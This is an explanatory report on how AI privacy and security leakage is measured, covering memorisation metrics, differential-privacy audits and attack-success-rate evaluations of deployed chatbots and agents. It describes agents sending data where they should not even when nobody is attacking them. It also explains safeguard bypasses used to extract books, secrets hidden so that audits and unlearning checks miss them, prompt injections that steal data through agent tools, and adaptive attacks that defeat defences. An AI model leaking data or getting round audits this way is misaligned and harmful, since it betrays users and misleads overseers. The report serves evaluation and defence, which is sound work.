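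An exact-match test also counts a passage as safe if the model changes a single comma. Near-verbatim tests allow a set number of differences. For whole books, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, find runs of words that match the book and join runs separated by only a few words. They discard any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, then divide the number of matching words left by the length of the book. The metric was designed for copyright disputes, and its 100-word minimum makes chance matches very unlikely. However, a recited home address, the kind of leak the shop's customers care about, would score zero.

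Extraction tests can also give false positives. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that some text outside a model's training data was also easy to extract. A model may complete a standard legal notice correctly without having seen the document it came from. Testers therefore need a control group of similar text that the model can't have trained on. Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested, and none of the models could continue it.

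### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation deals with predictable text by measuring the difference that including one record makes:

counterfactual memorisation = average score on the record when it is in the training data − average score when it isn't

The tester trains many models on different subsets of the data, as for LiRA, and scores each model on the record, for instance by the share of the record's tokens it predicts correctly. The record's counterfactual memorisation is the average score of the models that trained on it minus the average score of those that didn't. If these averages are 90% and 40% for a customer's complaint, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.5. For the date of the Battle of Waterloo, they might be 99% and 98%, a difference of only 0.01, because the models also learn the date from other pages.

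The same subtraction can hide a leak. If a private phone number appears on fifty web pages, removing one page changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero even if every model can reproduce the number. The tester can partly fix this by treating all fifty copies as one record, but must first find them all.

Another drawback, according to Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025) in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, is that the score is an average over many training runs, so it doesn't describe the particular model a company deploys. They propose a measure that takes less computation, which the developer calculates during the real training run. Each record pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and a record's score is higher the more its push differs from those of the others. This score tracks an upper limit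 on how much the model can reveal about whether the record was in the training data. Their measure adds little computation to training, but an outsider can't calculate it from the finished model.

### Differential privacy

The metrics so far describe what a test found. Differential privacy limits what any test could find. It is a property of the training procedure, which involves some randomness. Take two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models. The procedure is differentially private with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) if:

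P(model in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without the record) + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect. With ε = 1, including the record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ.

That allowance, δ, should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A program that published each of a million customer records with a probability of 0.1% would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, yet it would expose about 1,000 people.

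The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which an attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) defines the guarantee as a limit on how well a statistical test can trade one kind of error against the other. The limit applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981% at the same false-positive rate, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ε = 8 limits the attack to about 30% of members.

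Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping each record's influence on a training step and adding random noise. More noise lowers ε but makes the model less useful. NIST's draft guide, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), warns that a breach of the raw data removes the protection entirely, however low ε is. It also shows that two guarantees with the same ε and δ aren't directly comparable if their units of privacy differ. If the shop's guarantee is ε = 1 for each chat, a customer with ten chats has a guarantee of only ε = 10 for all of them together.

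The final version of the guide, SP 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025. It is meant to help organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy, such as a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Co-author Gary Howarth told NIST's news service that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness, and that each use of the method needs its own decision. The 2023 draft described the guide as a first step towards standards that would prescribe parameter settings and make certification possible.

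In the meantime, organisations can look at the epsilon values others have chosen. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public register of these values in 2019, and OpenDP, a project based at Harvard, announced the launch of a version in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). Entries cover details such as the privacy parameters and the unit of privacy, which Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) discussed with people who use differential privacy in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a draft by Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025), sets out NIST's proposal to host the register. Auditors can compare an organisation's epsilon with those in the register, but a commonly used value is not necessarily safe.

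### Turning an attack into a lower bound

A claimed epsilon comes from a mathematical proof about the training procedure, and the software may contain a mistake that the proof doesn't cover. An auditor can check the claim by running an attack and rearranging the limit on its true-positive rate:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack identifies 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3.0.

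The true-positive and false-positive rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for sampling error. If an attack flags 200 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, and every trial is independent, a cautious auditor would calculate exact 95% confidence intervals and use the lower end for the true-positive rate (17.6%) and the upper end for the false-positive rate (1.8%). The lower bound on ε then falls to about 2.3. That would still refute a developer's claim of ε = 2, and it would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but wouldn't confirm it, because a better attack might produce a bound above 8.

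The size of the test also limits what it can show. Even a perfect attack, which flags all 1,000 members and none of the 1,000 non-members, would show only that ε is at least about 5.6. An auditor would need many more trials to refute a claim of ε = 8.

The probabilities in the definition refer to repeated training, so strictly each trial is a separate training run, with or without the record. Few developers would pay for 2,000 of them. Thomas Steinke and colleagues devised a cheaper audit that needs only one run. The tester prepares many canaries, includes or omits each at random, and then guesses which ones the model trained on. Guesses about a single model aren't independent, so this audit needs its own statistical formula.

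### What an outsider can measure

The shop controls its own fine-tuning, so it can plant canaries and may be able to afford to train reference models. Outsiders testing a closed commercial model, which people can use but not download, have far fewer options.

| Metric | What the tester needs | Main cost | Can an outsider test a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary exposure | Control of the training data, and token probabilities | Scoring the alternatives | Only if the developer plants the canaries |
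| Membership inference with LiRA | Similar data, the training method, and the model's loss on each record | Dozens or hundreds of reference models | No |
| Verbatim extraction | Training text, and a model that continues text | One query per passage | Rarely, because chatbots tend to answer a passage instead of continuing it |
| Repeated-sampling extraction | Training text, and ideally token probabilities | One query per passage with probabilities, many without | Only by making the attempts |
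| Near-verbatim extraction of books | A copy of the book, and ordinary access | From under $1 to about $135 per book in 2025 tests | Yes |
| Counterfactual memorisation | The training data and method | Many retrained models | No |
| Differential privacy | Control of the training method | A less useful model | No, an outsider depends on the developer's claim |

Some of these measurements would be difficult even for a developer. Training 128 reference models the size of a leading commercial model would cost far more than building the model itself. Developers can run LiRA on smaller versions, but the results may not apply to the full-size model. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, vulnerability didn't rise or fall steadily with model size when the amount of training data grew too.

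Outsiders have had their clearest success extracting books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro for $2.44, and 70.3% from Grok 3 for $8.16. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

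These figures show what was possible in the most successful settings, and the researchers mostly chose books that another model had already memorised heavily. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4% of the Harry Potter book was about 3,200 words. A refusal doesn't show that the text is absent from the model. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted a request that it had refused earlier.

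Membership tests through a commercial model's public interface have been less successful. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, test whether a whole collection of documents was in the training data, which is easier than testing a single record because weak signals from many documents can be combined. They have the model predict selected tokens in each document twice, once with extracts from similar documents in the prompt and once without. The extracts tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text but interfere with predictions on memorised text. A test with 100 documents, 16 tokens per document and two predictions per token takes at most 3,200 queries.

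On 11 downloadable models with known training data, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar collections with an average AUC of 0.95. It worked much less well on commercial models. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, collections that the researchers expected to be familiar scored about the same as texts from 2026. The test was unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because, in 93% of the replies without extracts, the models responded as an assistant instead of continuing the document. The method also requires the user to write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature that some providers have withdrawn from their newer models.

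## Do the training-data leakage metrics agree with one another?

Training-data leakage metrics often disagree. Two tests can give opposite results for the same record even when the testers run both correctly. Extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce a text, while membership inference depends on how much training raised that likelihood.

Suppose the shop's old support chats include a well-known software licence and a customer's home address. After training, the model completes the licence 90% of the time, but a model trained without the shop's copy would do so 89% of the time. Training also raises the chance of completing the address from one in a billion to one in a million. An extraction test detects only the licence. A membership test with reference models detects only the address, because training made the address a thousand times more likely and barely changed the probability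 of the licence.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* reports that, in a small model fine-tuned on company emails, membership attacks that used the model's raw confidence in a text tracked extraction fairly closely. Attacks that corrected for how predictable the text was tracked it less closely, although one of them was the best at finding members. On a larger scale, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), a later version of the LiRA study by Hayes and colleagues, found no correlation between a record's vulnerability to membership inference and to extraction. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang and Baracaldo, 2025) found that membership attacks also differ markedly from one another, and proposes combining several.

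Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, see more in common among the metrics. They argue that most leakage scores measure whether the model gives a token more probability than some reference would, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorised. If the reference is random guessing, everything the model has learned counts. If it is a general language model, ordinary English doesn't count. If it is a model trained on the other half of the same data, whatever the two halves share doesn't count either. On this view, a standard could remove much of the disagreement by specifying a reference. But it would also have to specify which prompts to test, because a comparison made on the wrong text can miss a secret.

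### Secrets that one kind of test misses

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that a low result on extraction places no limit on a loss-based score, and vice versa. Loss-based scores use only the probabilities a model gives as it reads the record's own text. The usual estimates of counterfactual memorisation are scores of this kind.

A model can memorise a secret that is still very hard to extract. For example, a model might give equal probability to four candidates for each token of a four-token secret, with one candidate correct each time. An untrained model would spread probability over thousands of tokens, so the loss on the secret has dropped sharply and a loss-based audit flags it. An attacker, however, faces 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations, and a list of 16 guesses would include the secret 6.25% of the time. When Che and colleagues built this into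 a small model, Pythia-410m, a loss detector separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly. Taking the most probable token at each step failed to recover them, and lists of 16 guesses succeeded in 1 trial out of 16. This protection is fragile, because in the mathematical version even a slight preference for the correct tokens would reveal the secret.

A secret can also be easy to extract even though loss-based scores do not detect it. This happens when the model outputs the secret in response to one particular prompt, but its predictions on the record's own text are the same as if it had not been trained on the secret. In the proof, extraction succeeds every time and every loss-based score is exactly zero.

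Real training came close to that result. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two downloadable models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, to hold hidden secrets of this kind. The right prompt recovered at least 98% of them. The standard extraction test, which prompts the model with the text before the secret, recovered none. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest of five common membership detectors flagged 8% to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Each of those rates comes from only 48 planted secrets, so the true figures could be as high as 18% to 35%. Longer secrets were easier to detect because the model had also learned which of their tokens follow one another.

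| Planted secret | Standard extraction test | Common membership detectors | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, one or two tokens | Recovers none | Flag 8% to 23% | Separates perfectly |
| Hidden, 16 tokens | Recovers none | Flag 94% to 98% | Separates perfectly |
| Hidden by someone who also runs the service | Recovers none | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Mixed in with 255 equally likely decoys | Recovers none | Flag it | Flags it |

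LiRA does well here, but few outside testers can run it. Short secrets also matter, since a diagnosis or PIN can fit into one or two tokens.

To hide a secret this way, the attacker has to control the training run, as a dishonest developer, a fine-tuning contractor or a compromised supplier would. The threat model excludes someone who can only add documents to another party's training data. If the run also trains on the record in the ordinary way, the loss-based scores rise and the secret is no longer hidden. The attack therefore poses little risk to an organisation that trains its own model honestly, but more to a buyer or regulator who accepts a loss-based result from a developer with a reason to pass. Che and colleagues also point to a related problem that needs no malicious trainer. Earlier researchers got a commercial chatbot to recite training text by using prompts unrelated to that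 text.

Deletion checks have the same weakness. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their data, and a developer may respond with "unlearning", further training meant to remove a text from the model. Che and colleagues planted an ordinary secret and a hidden one in each model, then ran two unlearning methods until a standard check classed the content as forgotten. Recovery of the ordinary secrets fell from 92% in Pythia and 83% in Qwen to 12% or less. The check also classed the hidden secrets as forgotten, but the right prompt still recovered them every time in three of the four runs and 81% of the time in the fourth.

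### When a canary test is informative

Canaries give testers a known target, but testers learn little about the model from one that anyone could guess. Che and colleagues measure guessability with min-entropy, which is −log₂(p) bits when the best single guess at a secret is right with probability p. A random six-digit door code has 19.9 bits, while a customer's home city has only 2.3 bits if one in five customers lives in the most common city.

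The rule follows from differential privacy. If a developer's guarantee has parameter ε and a negligible δ, an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. With m guesses at a secret of min-entropy H, the chance of guessing it is at most m × 2^(−H). To keep the risk of extraction at or below τ, it is therefore enough that e^ε × m × 2^(−H) ≤ τ, which rearranges to:

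H ≥ ε × log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

For ε = 4, one guess and a 10% risk, this gives 5.77 + 3.32 = 9.09 bits, which means the best guess must be right at most about once in 546 tries.

Above that threshold, an extraction rate clearly over 10%, after allowing for sampling error, contradicts the claim of ε = 4. Below it, the canary can be extracted more than 10% of the time without violating the guarantee, so the test can't refute the claim. A random four-digit code has 13.3 bits of entropy, which is enough for this test. With ε = 8 the threshold rises to 14.9 bits, so a four-digit code is too short, but a six-digit code is still long enough. Planting a canary several times multiplies the ε term by the number of copies, so ten copies under ε = 1 would need 17.7 bits.

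Che and colleagues tried this on a Pythia-410m model trained with ε = 4. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below 9.09 bits. It reproduced none of the 39 canaries above that threshold, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.4%. The fine-tuned model leaked no canaries on either side of the threshold. An auditor who recovered a third of the easier canaries from another model could not tell whether that model had leaked anything.

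Testers can also misjudge a canary if they go by how unusual it seems. The relevant measure is the probability of the most likely value the canary could have had, not of the value the tester drew. In one set of 240 canaries, 140 looked improbable enough to pass but came from contexts where some value was easy to guess.

Testers can avoid the problem by making canaries very random. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) includes canaries of 60 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 260,000, which gives each one more than 1,000 bits of entropy. Such strings look nothing like a customer's chat, however, and the paper tests them alongside real emails. It scores the same canaries by both reconstruction and membership inference, which is useful because membership tests have no entropy threshold. In Che and colleagues' experiment, membership tests worked almost perfectly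 both above and below 9.09 bits. A membership test is the better choice for details such as a customer's city or blood type, which will always be easy to guess.

The same guarantee can also limit two metrics very differently. With ε = 4, an attacker who has one guess at a random six-digit code succeeds at most about once in 18,000 tries, but a counterfactual memorisation score could still reach 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. A developer who quotes ε = 4 as protection against "memorisation" is therefore offering strong protection against guessing the code but almost no limit on the counterfactual memorisation score.

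### Memorised or merely common

Models can also guess some real records without memorising them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how metrics disagree about a common phrase such as "Good morning". A measure based on how well the model recalls the phrase flags it as memorised, while one that accounts for how well the model could predict it from the rest of the language probably wouldn't.

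*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats successful extraction as proof that a text was in the training data, but does not assume that every training text can be extracted. That is reasonable for a long passage from a novel. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested how well it holds for shorter text. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate reflected good prediction rather than memorization. With 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in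 the training data.

Newer text isn't always available for comparison. The prior-aware metric, from Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, needs only the finished model and a sample of passages like those it trained on. A passage counts as memorised if it meets two conditions:

- The model is reasonably likely to produce the ending after the correct opening. For four-token endings, the researchers required a probability above 1%.
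- The ending is much likelier after its own opening than after other openings. They estimated the second probability by trying 5,000 random passages.

A passage naming Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, had a ratio of only 3.0, while one naming a particular computer power supply had a ratio of 1,560. In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under earlier metrics failed the new test. The failure rate was highest for short names, but it was about 40% even in a set of longer sequences that each appear only once in the training data.

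Across 50 test passages, the metric had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. It should also detect a private phone number that appears on fifty web pages, which counterfactual memorisation can miss. Random passages almost never lead to that number, so its ratio would stay high.

The ratio's weak point is its cut-off, which Tiwari and colleagues set separately for each model using text they knew was easy to predict. This doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. Cooper and colleagues choose the false-positive rate first and calculate the cut-off from it. For 50-token endings, the prior-aware metric discards about 40% of one collection as common, while the Wikipedia comparison puts false positives at 5% or less. The models and texts differ, so the figures don't directly conflict, but a developer could choose the correction that gives the more flattering result.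 Tiwari and colleagues also warn that their metric is not a limit on what an attacker could extract. A common phrase can still be a leak if it completes a sentence about a named patient.

### Leaks without an attack

Most of these tests measure what training data a determined tester can get out of a model, but a customer may care more about what leaks when nobody is trying to extract it. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared both kinds of leakage in three models whose training data is fully public, so they could check every output against all of it. They counted outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

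Prompting the models with the openings of training documents produced such a run in 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs. The rate was 0.4% to 0.9% for everyday sentences and 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences close to the training material. With no prompt, the rate was 1.9% for one pairing of model and training data, but it matched or exceeded the attack's rate for the other three and reached 41.4% for OLMo 3 32B. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was licences, code and templates, but two of the models also produced passages that occur only once in their training data, at rates similar to the attack's.

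Barmina and colleagues turn each comparison into a propensity score:

propensity = rate without an attack / (rate without an attack + rate under attack)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. A prefix attack on randomly chosen documents would therefore have badly understated how much training text this model produces on its own.

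The score doesn't show how often a model leaks, since a model that leaks 1% of the time in both settings gets the same 0.5 as one that leaks 40% of the time in both. Barmina and colleagues therefore report the two rates alongside it. They also state that their method is not an audit instrument, and that a low score is not evidence that a given document is safe. They tested models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and that training could change the results in either direction. Few customers send a chatbot an empty message, so the results for ordinary sentences are probably the better guide to everyday use.

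### What a standard would have to fix

A requirement to "measure memorisation" would leave developers free to choose a test that their model passes. A standard would need at least one extraction test and one membership test, because each can find secrets that the other misses. It would also need to account for correct guesses, either by running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data or, for canaries, by setting a minimum entropy.

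Leakage metrics should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* more probability than it gave any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the lowest probabilities that still counted as memorised, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. They propose reserving "extractable" for text that passes both tests. A limited search can also miss leaks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) measures this by planting 16-character secrets in models, training the models to refuse requests for them, and comparing what different searches find.

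A standard would also have to specify the tester's access, since most outsiders can run only some of these tests. More queries may not help a tester who doesn't trust the developer. Che and colleagues' hardest case is a model that behaves exactly like a clean one except on one specific prompt, so an auditor would have to inspect the training data and the software that serves the model.

There is still a good case for a single number. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs results from the same test, and even a flawed test may rank them correctly. *Beyond Indistinguishability* proposes the extraction cost b, which means that an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to extract any protected passage of a set length. The paper argues that "one scalar simplifies comparison" and is clearer for governance than a pair of numbers.

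A flawed test ranks models correctly only if its errors are about the same for each model, and the evidence here suggests they are not. Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of extractable text that is merely common generally grows with model size, so a raw extraction rate would make large models look worse than they are. The extraction cost falls to zero as soon as one passage comes out on the first try, so a model that recites a single licence would get the same score as one that recites a thousand customer records. The cost estimate also assumes that the text before a passage is the best prompt for extracting it, which is untrue of the secrets that Che and colleagues hid.

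A shared extraction test is still worth having, because without one buyers can't compare leakage across models. Every developer could be required to report the result, provided that they report the membership result and the guessing baseline beside it. They should report those two even when the extraction rate is low, especially if they also controlled the training run.

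## What do security evaluations of running AI systems measure?

A support chatbot can leak information that was never in its training data. When it answers a customer, its input includes the shop's instructions, some help pages and the customer's orders, and it may be able to send emails. Evaluators test for such leaks by attacking the running system and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. This rate is outcome evidence, which frameworks rarely require, but changing the conditions can move it from about 1% to over 95% for the same defence.

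### Instructions, documents and other people's data

A system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator gives a model before every conversation. A shop's system prompt might include discount rules that it doesn't want customers to see. Many products also look up documents and add them to the model's context. Leaks of the system prompt or these documents are fairly simple to measure because the testers have the original text. They compare each reply with the original and count a leak if enough of the text matches.

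In 2024, Divyansh Agarwal and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether ten models would leak instructions and documents from four subject areas. On average, the first request succeeded 17.7% of the time, and a follow-up message in the same conversation raised the rate to 86.2%. Those models are now old, but a test that stopped after one message would have missed most of the leaks.

To check whether a system reveals other people's data, testers can plant invented records and search its replies for them, as in the shop's rewritten requirement. Google uses a related method to test for prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants text in something the AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system treats it as instructions. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes software that writes the injections automatically. Google then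 tries each injection on a varied set of conversations that the software hasn't seen and measures the attack success rate across them. An injection tailored to one known conversation would succeed more often, but a real attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't know what each visitor has told their assistant.

### Data sent out through an agent's tools

An agent is an AI system that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. An injection can turn those tools against the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker take data without the user doing anything.

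Testers can measure data theft by planting a secret where the agent will find it and checking whether it reaches the attacker. OpenAI ran such a test with GPT-Red, a model it trains to find successful prompt injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that were not in its training, and obtained sensitive data in more of them than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack. With ten tasks, a single success changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

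Agents also leak data when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra sent data where it shouldn't in 4.5% of cases, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 8.8%. Both had the default policy, which tells them when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, the rates were 4.3% and 14.1%, so it helped Sol but made no clear difference for Astra. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so everyday rates should be lower.

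### Copies of the model

Attackers can also use a model's answers to copy it through distillation, one of the threats in NIST's draft on AI data centres. Researchers often measure the copy's fidelity, the share of test questions on which it gives the same answer as the original, and the number or cost of the queries needed to make it.

An attacker can sometimes recover some of a model's actual weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary paid access to reconstruct the final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also learned the models' internal widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not published. The final layer is a small part of a model. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack.

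Distillation is harder to measure because someone else holds the copy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese AI companies. That figure includes only the copying attempts Anthropic detected, and it doesn't measure how many went undetected or how closely the resulting models match Claude.

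### Encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on a café's network can detect the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation without reading its words. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft asked 28 models questions about money laundering, mixed with unrelated questions. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets as the answers streamed in, then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from this data.

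McDonald and Bar Or mainly measured precision, the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the software flagged. High precision is harder to achieve because sensitive conversations are rare. When they considered a ratio of 10,000 ordinary conversations to each target, they still reached 100% precision for many models while finding 5% to 20% of the targets. Padding the packets, sending tokens in batches and adding dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely. An auditor has to record network traffic to test for this leak.

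### How the number of attempts changes the rate

Suppose each attempt to hijack the shop's chatbot has a 1% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, by the same formula used for repeated sampling in extraction tests. A fraudster who scripts 100 attempts is therefore more likely than not to hijack a chatbot that is "99% secure" per attempt.

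Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares these results with those expected if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

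The gap probably exists because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed within a few attempts, and further attempts add less and less because the remaining situations are harder. The formula would also mislead an auditor who knew only the 63% figure. Assuming independent attempts, the auditor would infer a success rate of 1% per attempt, which is nearly five times too low. Readers can't reliably calculate the rate at one number of attempts from the rate at another, so developers need to measure it at several.

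The attack success rate also depends on what the attacker can reach. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%.

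### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests whether a defence stops those attacks, but an adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much attack success rates can depend on whether the attacks are adapted to the defence. Two of the defences it tests change the layout of the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Attacks that an automated search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

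The problem extends beyond those two. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work that bypassed 12 defences and another study that bypassed all eight it tried. A low attack success rate against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence would resist a determined attacker. These results concern particular defences, often on older models, so they don't show that every current product would fail 95% of the time.

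"Adaptive" also needs a definition. The web-agent study tests attacks in three settings, any of which an auditor could repeat. The weaker attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and landing page, while the adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and see its responses. In the third setting, the attacker reuses pages optimised against a different agent, without querying the target.

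Attackers can also adapt their prompts over the course of a conversation. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% for single prompts to 73.3% for conversations, while three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations. Turning on reasoning mode cut the conversation rate for Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a result for that model is ambiguous unless it specifies whether reasoning was on.

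Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) shows that Cisco's charts include approximate 95% confidence intervals. These matter for the longer test, in which each model had about 97 conversations if Cisco divided them evenly. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 16.2% and GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7%.

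### The judge

Testers also need a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. This is easy when the attack tries to extract a planted secret, because software can check whether the exact text was leaked. Harmful advice is harder to score, and testers usually have another AI model score it.

When few attacks succeed, small errors in judging which ones did can seriously distort the measured success rate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A judge that recognises all five but wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes will report about 15 successes, three times the true number. Even if the developer reduced the true success rate to zero, the measured rate would still be 1%.

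Human judges also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher said they had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Whether the attack succeeded depends partly on whether a success has to be useful to a criminal, which the tester should decide beforehand. Benchmarks also need checking. *Gray Swan*, a profile of the firm, reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading errors in a prompt-injection benchmark, and that the published results for Claude Mythos Preview use the corrected grades.

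### The MLCommons benchmark

One remedy for differing conditions is to have everyone run the same test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed benchmarks for AI hardware, has drafted one for jailbreaks, which are inputs that a user writes to get around a system's safety rules. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes three steps:

1. Measure how safely the system answers ordinary hazardous requests, using an existing safety benchmark.
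2. Apply a standard set of jailbreaks to the same system.
3. Subtract the second safety score from the first, with the same automated judge scoring both.

MLCommons calls the drop in a system's safety score under attack the resilience gap. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark covered 39 systems that work with text and 5 that also accept images. Safety scores fell under attack by an average of 19.81 percentage points for the text systems and 25.27 points for those that also accept images. Of the 39 text systems, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists three systems with the second-highest grade, "Very Good", and none with "Excellent".

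A small gap isn't necessarily good. If one system's score falls from 95% to 75% and another's from 60% to 50%, the second has half the gap but is much less safe under attack. Buyers would need both scores, but they can't look up a particular product in this version because MLCommons anonymised the results.

MLCommons also acknowledges that the test is in English, that each attack is a single message, and that the judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. Cisco (2026) argues that single-message benchmarks, including this one's parent, AILuminate, understate the risk from persistent attackers. The test mainly checks for harmful answers, such as help with violent crime, so the shop would learn little from it about leaked addresses.

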